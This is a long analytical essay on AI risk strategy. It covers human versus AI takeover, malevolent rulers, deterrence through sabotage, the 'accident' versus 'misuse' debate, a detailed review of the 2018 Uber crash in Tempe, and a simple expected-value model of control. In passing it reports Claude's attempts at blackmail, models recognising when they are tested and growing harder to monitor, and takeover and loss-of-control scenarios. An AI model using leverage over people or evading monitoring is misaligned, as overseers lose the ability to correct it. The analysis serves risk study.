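Davidson (2025), in a rough research note titled *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans against the objection's assumption that a human takeover would be the lesser evil. He first compares an average person with an average AI, and expects the AI to behave better by human standards. He argues that evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers mostly reward their AIs for being honest, kind and helpful. Developers can also watch their AIs far more closely than any society watches its citizens.

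But the average AI wouldn't seize power, and neither would the average person, so Davidson compares the AIs and people that would. This counts against the AI, because a takeover means its training failed, though he thinks it counts only moderately. A takeover mainly shows that developers failed to make the AI accept correction, but they could still have given it fairly decent aims. People willing to take over a country, meanwhile, are likely to be self-obsessed, and some would be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI clever enough to take over the world to make fewer catastrophic mistakes afterwards.

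The politeness of today's AI systems is weak evidence that future ones will behave well. Davidson admits that developers will probably train future AIs mostly on automated tasks, with rewards for things like finishing on schedule, and that the resulting AIs might fill the future with something almost worthless to people. Claude's attempts at blackmail also suggest that good behaviour in ordinary conversation is a poor guide to how an AI would act when it had something to lose.

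Davidson's comparison at least shows that we can't rank the two dangers by assuming that human rulers would keep human values. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, had already examined who tends to gain power. They call people malevolent if they show strong signs of at least some of the four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think Hitler, Mao and Stalin all had such traits, and that people like them may be overrepresented among leaders because they crave power and are good at getting it. If such a ruler had aligned AI and technology that kept him alive indefinitely, he might never leave office.

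Accidents are one of the dangers they list. Psychopathic people take extreme risks, so one who ran an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. If that is right, even someone who cares only about accidents should care about the builder's character.

Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that connects malevolent leaders with these wider risks "fairly weak". Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, which would exaggerate the pattern. The idea is also hard to act on, because a clever person can lie on a personality test, and many dictators successfully posed as selfless. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommends the field only sometimes, because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its priority areas.

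Beliefs may matter as much as personality. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 largely to fanatical ideologies such as Nazism and totalitarian communism. It also reports a survey of 1,084 people about punishment. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent gave answers implying that at least one percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, compared with 11 to 14 percent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan. The survey averaged fewer than 200 people per country, and some may have been repeating religious doctrine about hell, so the figures are a poor guide to what anyone would do with power. The conclusion that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia" is better supported by the historical record.

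### Terrorists, rivals and runaway AI in one strategy

Terrorists can do enormous harm without controlling a government. Amodei thinks people have been fairly safe from them so far because few people have both the ability and the wish to cause mass death. Somebody who knows how to make a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had a member trained in virology but still failed to make weapons out of anthrax or Ebola. An AI that could guide anyone through the process would give a disturbed loner the skills of a virologist.

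The evidence is stronger for hacking than for biology. Amodei reports that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, some of them on a large scale and for state-sponsored spying. He worries more about biology, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders with good AI may be able to keep up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more pessimistic about defending power and water systems, whose operators can leave known software flaws unfixed for years. On biology, they report that some AI systems without safeguards beat experts on many virology benchmarks. High scores show knowledge that an attacker would need, but they don't show that the attacker could do the laboratory work.

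Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang treat rival states, terrorists and loss of control as connected threats to national security. Their analysis gives each threat about two pages but divides the remedies less evenly. About nine pages cover preventing the spread of dangerous AI by securing chips and secrets and adding safeguards, including two pages on loss of control. Another seven cover economic and military competitiveness, though these include advice on aligning AI agents.

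Hendrycks and his co-authors concede more about accidents than Aschenbrenner or Amodei does. They describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research on their own successors. Ten thousand copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed, might compress a decade of progress into a year. If people launched this at full speed, they think losing control would be "highly likely and the default", even with the best existing safeguards. They don't expect one technical solution to prevent that. They compare keeping control to steering a large institution, which can drift from its purpose and needs constant correction.

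Governments might risk extinction from AI because they fear losing to a rival. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. In an AI race, officials who thought losing to a rival was as bad as extinction might accept a risk above ten percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that if one country races to build superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Either way, rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. If every country knows this, none should dare to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because satellites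 could easily spot the site and China would not wait passively for the result. They also reject a voluntary pause, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could check who was complying.

This is a better account than Aschenbrenner's of how a rival would react to losing, but the threat may not last long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that sabotage would probably slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. If developers got very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would be left as a threat, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Like a lead in the race, deterrence would provide time, which somebody would still have to use to make AI safe.

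### Can the winner be trusted?

All of these writers have to judge whom to trust, and people often get that wrong. OpenAI's founders set out in 2015 to keep Google from controlling AI, and by 2017 two of them were worried about Musk. Dr. Reeves thinks he is protecting the world from the Pentagon. Governments are also hard to judge, because one that oppresses its own people may not plan to conquer anyone else.

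Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Chinese leadership's intentions, so he relies on its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the repression of Hong Kong. Amodei says he bears no animus towards China, and that its own people are the most likely victims of its government's AI. The danger to them is a good reason not to sell the government surveillance technology, but it doesn't show that China would attack a democracy. Amodei's stronger argument is that nuclear weapons might not deter a state with far better AI, so a democracy that fell behind would depend for its survival on the goodwill of a government it couldn't resist.

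Amodei accepts more readily than Aschenbrenner that a friendly winner could still become a tyrant. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He also fears drone armies with too few "fingers on the button", and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee them.

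The coup report also relies on checks of this kind. It calls for outside audits, openness about what AI systems can do, and government oversight that a company can't switch off. It acknowledges that a leader on the way to seizing power might remove many of these protections, but argues that each one makes the attempt harder and less tempting. Such checks are more promising than a search for trustworthy people because they protect against a builder who passes every test of character and changes later. But as one reader of the report pointed out, a leader who fears a coup can put his own allies in charge of supervising the laboratories and call that a safeguard.

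Aschenbrenner and Amodei say a lead leaves room for caution, but the hardest objection is that nothing forces the leader to use it that way. While self-improving AI would make a pause sensible, every further month of research would also be expected to bring greater military power. A country can also be two years ahead while two of its own companies are level with each other, and then neither company can stop for six months without falling behind the other. Amodei did delay a training run in 2026, which shows that a developer will sometimes pause, but that was a delay of weeks at one company, far less than the pause Aschenbrenner has in mind.

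Amodei's solution is to bind all the companies in democratic countries with the same laws, so that none loses by being careful. This would work if the laws existed and regulators could tell when a system was unsafe. By his own account, American policymakers have largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation he has asked for. If they adopted only the controls, American companies would have a longer lead but no obligation to use any of it on safety.

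## Blaming developers or changing their incentives

Amodei wants laws that bind every company because he thinks competition puts careful ones at a disadvantage. After a disaster, though, many people first want to know which person or company was careless and to see them punished. AI researchers disagree about which response does more good, and even about whether to use the word "accident."

### Is "accident" an excuse?

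Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to sorting AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, expects companies to release AI recklessly and leave other people to bear the harm, as he thinks they do with any unregulated dangerous technology. He argues that calling a resulting disaster an accident would make it sound unpredictable, and so excuse the people who should have known better. Calling it misuse would wrongly suggest that someone wanted the outcome. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but in Krueger's account most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

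Criminal law has names for the cases that these two words leave out. Someone can intend a harm, foresee it as a side effect of something else, knowingly risk it (recklessness), or overlook a risk that a sensible person would have noticed (negligence). A harm is a pure accident only if none of these applies. The hypothetical company that cut its testing from six months to six weeks was reckless if its managers knew what the tests might catch, and negligent if they never asked. Krueger thinks most of the danger from AI falls between intended harm and pure accident.

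Several people replied that "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper that separates misalignment from mistakes, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that excused people, because it suggests that the fault lay in the situation and not with any particular person or company. Krueger called this a good point. He still thought "structural" often described reality better, and he worried that blaming developers would lead people to conclude that developers only needed to be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

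Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, pointed out that President Carter's commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island" assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, answered that road safety experts are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. People evidently use the word both ways. Byrnes wants a short name for the case where AI kills everyone although the people who switched it on didn't want it to. When he tells newcomers that AI might kill everyone, they tend to assume that somebody will order it to, and he said they still assume so after he has corrected them 25 times. Krueger suggested "unintentional".

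One commenter proposed "gross negligence" or "recklessness" instead of "accident". Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought this would backfire. He expected that a researcher who heard about "recklessness risk" would notice that he didn't feel reckless and decide the warning was about somebody else. He also thought the term would get people arguing about who had a careless state of mind when they should be looking at the properties of the AI. His own objection to "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

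His worry about reckless feelings can be answered, because courts judge negligence by comparing what people did with what a careful person would have done, not by how they felt. This works well in a mature field, where an engineer who skips a standard test has plainly been careless. But nobody yet knows what adequate care looks like for an AI far more capable than its makers. If no existing test can find such a system's hidden goals, a court can't fault a company for not running one, and the only careless act left to blame is building the system at all. Krueger more or less accepts this. When Byrnes showed him a chart based on the assumption that somebody might write a manual for building safe AI, he replied that people could agree not to build it.

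Bensinger and Krueger were also classifying different things. If a would-be dictator's AI escaped his control, Bensinger would count that as accident risk, because the dictator's wishes had no effect on what happened. Krueger asks what people knew beforehand, and says that a known side effect is not an accident. A person can give both answers about the same event without contradiction. It is a mistake to infer from Bensinger's answer that nobody was to blame, or from Krueger's that a better-behaved company would have succeeded.

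### The crash in Tempe

Four years earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had proposed testing whether a risk is structural by asking if it would remain were any one person to behave differently. After an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

They tried this on a real case. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

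Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that commentators at first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision. It later emerged that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

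Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the vision system was at fault, Uber needed better software and perhaps better engineers. If the disabled brake was at fault, regulators could forbid developers to disable it and punish those who did. If the pressure was at fault, other engineers in the same position might have done the same. The remedy is then a rule that burdens every competitor equally, so that nobody gains by skipping the same precaution.

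The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American agency that investigates transport disasters, published its official report nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) supports the article's account only in part.

The vision explanation was better than they allowed. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its classification, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid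 one within Uber's limit on its braking. When Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later, the car identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds ahead and stopped in time.

The short version of the story also conflates two braking systems. Volvo had fitted its own emergency brake, and Uber turned it off whenever the self-driving software was running. Both companies told the investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the car had no way to prioritize one system if both tried to brake. When Uber's own software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the speed of impact.

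Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its emergency brake prevented a collision in 17 and cut the car's speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British firm, Thatcham Research, got a similar result on a track with a dummy and a bicycle. If Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant Volvo's brake, they were probably right that a working emergency brake would have saved her.

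Their explanation of why the engineers did it was less certain. The words they quote about "dangerous trade-offs with safety" match an investigation by Business Insider, which spoke to seven current and former employees in 2018 and saw internal documents. The employees said that managers feared for their highly paid jobs and were preparing a demonstration ride for the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. In November 2017 the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers emailed to say they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own.

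The timing suggests that they wanted a smoother ride, but the engineers gave safety as the reason in the email. They wrote that a sudden manoeuvre could itself cause a crash if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention. Fortune (2018) had already reported that Uber said it disabled Volvo's brake to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", which could mean either danger or embarrassment. The danger was probably real. In the 18 months before the crash, the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber from behind, possibly because the Uber had braked unexpectedly.

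None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions competitors or the chief executive. The employees could still be right, since few engineers would put in writing that they had disabled a brake to please their boss. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the motive depends on a few unnamed people, all of whom called the unit's culture toxic.

A less famous decision supports their argument better. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the staff in each test car from two to one. It told the NTSB that this let it put more cars on the road, and Business Insider's sources said it let the company log more miles without hiring more drivers. Uber later conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", which Business Insider linked to the industry's habit of counting the miles a car drove without human help. By December 2018 Uber had also solved the problem with the two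 brakes by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should have priority. It could presumably have done this before the fatal crash.

Krueger's reading also has support, because people had warned the managers. Sherman (2018) reports in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* that an Uber manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed senior management about how often the cars were having accidents. Business Insider reported that a lead safety driver sent the head of the unit a long list of complaints a couple of days before the crash. One of the drivers' main grievances was the switch to a single operator.

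### Who got the blame

The NTSB instead gave the probable cause as Vasquez's distraction by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which investigators thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber already banned operators from using phones while driving and could fire them for it. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators doing so, retrained nine and fired the other nine. But supervisors rarely watched the video from the camera that faced the operator, usually only after somebody had reported a colleague, and nobody had reported Vasquez. She had driven the same loop 73 times without trouble and had received a reward for her performance a few months earlier. The investigators blamed automation complacency,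 the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. They criticised Uber for not planning for it, since decades of research had shown that humans are very bad at this kind of monitoring.

Criminal blame, like the finding of probable cause, fell on Vasquez. Wamsley, in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, reported that a prosecutor found Uber not criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Her lawyer told the court that by leaving her alone in the car, Uber had made a crash only a matter of time. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only". The courts punished the person with the least say over how Uber ran its tests, although Uber settled a lawsuit brought by Herzberg's family.

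The NTSB's members disagreed about vocabulary much as Krueger and his critics did. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement to the board's "Highway Accident Report" saying that the event "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable. The rest of the report uses the word freely and still finds that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that hadn't put safety first, as quoted in ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

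Herzberg would probably have survived if the software had been better, if Volvo's automatic braking had been active, or if the operator had been paying attention. The three explanations are therefore compatible, and which one people call the real cause depends mostly on what they hope to fix. The structural view adds a possible reason why all the safeguards were missing on the same evening.

Only one of the NTSB's six recommendations was addressed to Uber. Some of the others asked the federal road safety regulator to require developers to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and to evaluate them. The rest asked Arizona and other states to approve a developer's safety plan before allowing tests. These remedies are structural because they would also bind Uber's competitors, but the investigators proposed them without finding that competition had caused anything. Such a rule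 helps whether engineers disable a brake out of vanity, haste or honest caution, so regulators don't need to establish the motive first. It also remains in force if a company leaves the business, whereas NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the agency closed its recommendation to Uber in April 2024, after another developer had acquired the self-driving unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the main obstacle to rules like these within a country is usually that regulators lack money and expertise. The obstacle is worse between countries because no authority stands above them. They quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to let weapons choose their own targets only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed. Arizona could have stopped every developer on its roads from taking the same shortcut as Uber,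 but nobody could impose such a limit on Work and his counterparts abroad.

### What airlines and hospitals learned about blame

Airlines and hospitals have argued about blame for much longer than AI companies have. In a 2000 article in the British Medical Journal, the psychologist James Reason contrasted a person approach to error with a system approach. Under the person approach, a patient gets the wrong drug because a nurse was careless, and the hospital retrains, disciplines or shames the nurse. Under the system approach, the hospital assumes that people will always make mistakes and asks why nothing caught this one. Reason pictured the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so harm gets through only when the holes line up. He noted that blaming an individual is satisfying, and that it is convenient for managers because it separates the mistake from their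 own actions.

The Tempe crash closely fits James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Uber disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking, removed the second operator and rarely reviewed the in-car video, so the last safeguard was one operator, who was looking at a phone.

Few people who accept Reason's argument want to forgive everything. In what safety experts call a just culture, an organisation punishes gross negligence and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws this line matters more than where it is drawn. A judge or manager who already knows that somebody died will find the danger obvious, even if it wasn't obvious to the person at the controls.

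Fear of punishment seems to keep people from reporting mistakes. When a report could lead to a prosecution or a newspaper story, Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 incident reports a year. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory and confidential, protected controllers who reported, and threatened penalties for those who didn't. They filed 980 reports in the first year, though several things changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the protection. In hospitals, Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that the units with the best-regarded nurse managers recorded more drug errors than other units. The most likely explanation is that their nurses were less afraid to admit mistakes, though she studied only a handful of units. More reports can help managers fix faults they would otherwise miss, but neither result shows that fewer passengers or patients died.

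The case for reducing blame to encourage reporting is weaker for AI companies than for nurses or air traffic controllers. The nurse in Reason's example works inside a system that other people designed, while a chief executive who shortens a test is one of the system's designers. Reason directs scrutiny towards managers, as Krueger does. AI companies also profit from the risks they take, unlike air traffic controllers.

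Protection from blame also depends on having somebody safe to report to. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, but several of the agencies investigating OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face can sue. Nguyen and colleagues built their case against OpenAI from the company's own disclosures, which has presumably made other companies' lawyers more wary of disclosure. Denmark's bargain suggests a compromise, in which the law would protect employees who report a fault and punish companies that hide one.

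Aviation became safe by learning from thousands of minor failures. That approach could work for today's AI agents, whose mistakes people usually survive, but not for the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, which would kill everyone. The threat of a later lawsuit also would not deter executives who expect to die in such a disaster, so for the worst outcomes any penalty has to apply while developers are taking the risk.

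### The autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Explaining his decision in posts on X, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of gambling with people's lives.

The rest of what he said was mostly about the race. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they needed to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but worried that people would cut corners as the pressure grew. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reported that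 he considered Anthropic sincere, but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He called for laboratories to agree on pace, and perhaps for a temporary ban on making models more capable. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, this is a structural argument, since he thought that even a company that understood the danger would keep racing.

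Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, although he considered the risk from present models low. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This is a clear example of the accident argument, since he fears what developers may build despite their best efforts.

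Press coverage gives some idea of which argument reached the public. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, led with the companies' conduct but put Hubinger's admission about the missing plan in the summary. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* also focused its headline on conduct, and described the danger as uncontrollable systems without adequate safeguards. The other three articles put extinction in their headlines. Insider.gr's translates as "AI will kill all humans", a much stronger claim than either man had made.

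The accusation didn't keep the accident argument out of the news, and it probably helped to get it in. Coxon's post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint, and Hubinger's estimate became news because it was a reply to a colleague who had just quit. But readers got the conclusion with little of the reasoning. Mint came closest to explaining why control is difficult, by reporting Coxon's remarks that models are becoming harder to monitor and can recognise when they are being tested. The articles gave more space to details about Coxon himself, such as the shares he gave up by leaving after four months. Five articles can't show what readers believed afterwards, but someone who read only the headlines about conduct could reasonably have concluded that a more responsible company would solve the problem, as Krueger feared.

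Executives have their own reasons to prefer the structural explanation. Insider.gr noted that in July several of them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that the world might need the option to buy time and warned that any company acting alone faces competitive pressure. That may well be true, but a company trying to excuse itself would say the same thing. A fair test is whether the signatories support a rule to relieve the pressure once somebody drafts one.

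Others targeted the companies more directly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If only a few leave, the companies can replace them, but will lose the people most likely to notice and report a fault. Bengio's advice makes more sense if many leave together, or if leaving lets them say things they couldn't say before, though Hubinger spoke bluntly while keeping his job.

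In November Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the companies' leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Their case is close to Krueger's argument, because it holds that the companies did wrong by going ahead when they knew the danger. Suing five competitors at once also avoided giving an advantage to any company left out, though a California court can do little about a laboratory in China. If the plaintiffs succeed, however, AI companies will learn that an honest estimate like Hubinger's can be used as evidence against them.

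## How far the answer depends on the difficulty of alignment

The more likely AI is to kill everyone, as Hubinger fears it might, the less it matters who builds it. Karnofsky made this point in the 2021 Cold Takes post that named the caution and competition frames. He listed the difficulty of alignment first among the open questions that would help people choose between the frames, ahead of others such as how soon powerful AI will arrive and whether it will improve suddenly or gradually.

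According to Karnofsky, people who think alignment is very hard want a lot of time and no race, while people who think it is easy, or that the whole worry is confused, care most about who builds advanced AI first. He wished he could say how much weight each frame deserves, but he couldn't. Simple arithmetic shows where his claim holds and where it needs qualifying.

### An illustration with invented numbers

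Suppose two groups might build the first powerful AI, and one of them would use it better than the other. Let *p* be the chance that the better group builds it, and *m* the chance that the AI escapes control, whoever builds it. If the better group keeps control, the result is worth *G*. If the worse group keeps control, it is worth *B*. Losing control is worth 0. Then:

expected value = (1 − *m*) × (*pG* + (1 − *p*)*B*)

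As in the earlier comparison of two companies, this multiplies the chance of keeping control by how good that control would be, averaged here over the two possible winners.

If *p* is 0.6, *G* is 1 and *B* is 0.5, control is worth 0.8 on average. Raising *p* by one percentage point makes control worth 0.005 more, but that gain only counts if the AI stays under control, so it has to be multiplied by 1 − *m*. Raising *m* by one percentage point lowers the expected value by 0.008.

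A policy of hurrying the better group along might raise *p* by one percentage point but make an accident somewhat more likely. If *m* is 0.1, the policy is worth adopting only if it adds less than about 0.56 points to *m*. If *m* is 0.9, the limit is about 0.06 points. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard should therefore accept only a ninth as much extra accident risk as someone who puts *m* at 0.1, which is a numerical version of Karnofsky's claim.

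With these values, though, cutting *m* by a point is worth more than raising *p* by a point even when alignment is easy. People who prioritize who builds the AI need a further argument, such as that *p* is easier to change or that the outcome under the worse group is worth much less than 0.5.

Suppose *B* is −0.5, a regime worse than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship that tortures its subjects. Control is then worth only 0.4 on average, and each point of *p* adds 0.015 before multiplying by 1 − *m*. Raising *p* by a point is worth more than cutting *m* by a point as long as *m* is below about 0.73. The table gives the most extra accident risk, in points of *m*, that a one-point gain in *p* would justify.

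| Chance of losing control (*m*) | *B* = 0.5 | *B* = 0 | *B* = −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 1.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Raising *m* from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the limit by less than half, while lowering *B* from 0.5 to −0.5 multiplies it by six. Two people may therefore want similar policies even if one thinks an accident is unlikely and the other thinks it is as likely as not. If they disagree about the rival, they may want opposite policies even when they agree about accidents. The difficulty of alignment outweighs everything else only when *m* is close to 1.

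The formula also has the uncomfortable implication that it can be better for the AI to escape. If *B* is −0.5 and the better group has less than a one-in-three chance of winning, control has a negative value on average. Anyone who says that a rival's victory would be worse than extinction, and also thinks the rival will probably win, has to accept this conclusion.

### What the formula leaves out

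The most obvious simplification is that *m* is the same for both groups, and Amodei disagrees with it. In a November 2026 essay, he argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the right choices can make them very small. Suppose *m* is 0.3 for the better group and 0.6 for the worse one, with *B* back at 0.5. A point of *p* then adds 0.005, compared with about 0.003 if both groups had the average risk. But if the better-intentioned group is the careless one, so that the two risks are swapped, a point of *p* adds only 0.0005 and it hardly matters who wins.

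In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that careless builders can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. In the formula, he thinks even the most careful builder has a high *m*. If *m* were 0.85 for the better group and 0.95 for the other, a point of *p* would add about 0.001. The better group would be three times as likely to keep control but would still usually fail.

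A single action can change both *p* and *m*, as when a country hurries now so that it can be cautious later. If *m* is 0.3, *p* is 0.6 and *B* is 0.5, the expected value is 0.56. Hurrying might raise *p* to 0.65. If the country then uses its lead to release more products and *m* rises to 0.33, the expected value falls slightly, to 0.55. If it uses its lead for testing and *m* falls to 0.25, the expected value rises to 0.62. Whether the country was right to hurry depends on what it does afterwards and on how its rivals react. The formula leaves out rivals' reactions, which models of AI races are meant to capture.

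People also disagree about *B*, often without saying so. Karnofsky wrote in a footnote to his list of bad outcomes that a world of hostile coalitions could be worse than misaligned AI if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering. He also expected people to be overconfident about who the "good guys" are. This matters because a 30 percent chance of having backed the wrong group cuts the average benefit of each point of *p* by 60 percent.

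The better group may not stay better, either, so anyone who helps a democracy get ahead today has to allow for the chance that it turns authoritarian. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from May and June. The median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040.

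Finally, the formula assumes that somebody builds the AI. At *m* = 0.9 and *B* = 0.5, building it has an expected value of only 0.08, so not building it would be better if a world without it were worth more than that. The formula also treats every point of *m* as equally easy to remove. In practice, if alignment is easy, developers will probably solve it while making a working product, and if it is close to impossible, more research will hardly help. Extra alignment research probably achieves most when the difficulty is somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* takes seriously scenarios ranging from ones where the safety problems are easy to ones where building safe systems is extremely difficult.

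### How researchers estimate the risk

Nobody can measure *m*, because nobody has built the kind of AI it refers to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. Insiders instead share personal guesses of p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

Karnofsky relied on an informal 2021 survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. One question was about the existential risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, which is fairly close to *m*, and another was about the risk from humanity doing too little technical safety research. Answers to the two questions were similar and ranged from under 5 percent to over 95 percent. Karnofsky took this as evidence that even the few people who had thought hardest about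 the problem had reached no consensus. One commenter noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower averages.

The estimates depend heavily on whom the surveyors ask. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed thousands of published AI researchers in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, everyone answered two questions about outcomes like human extinction, in one of several wordings. The median answer was 10 percent for one wording and 5 percent for the others. In 2025 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reported that existential threats were not what worried them most. This is compatible with the 5 percent median, since someone can believe there is a small chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud.

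People who work on AI safety give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to have them published. The median was 25 percent, the mean 34 percent, and the range 5 to 95 percent. Nine of the 59 said 70 percent or more. People in this field chose their careers because they were worried, so a high average is to be expected. A critic complained that the organisers had partly invited people who agreed with them, and guessed that the guests represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

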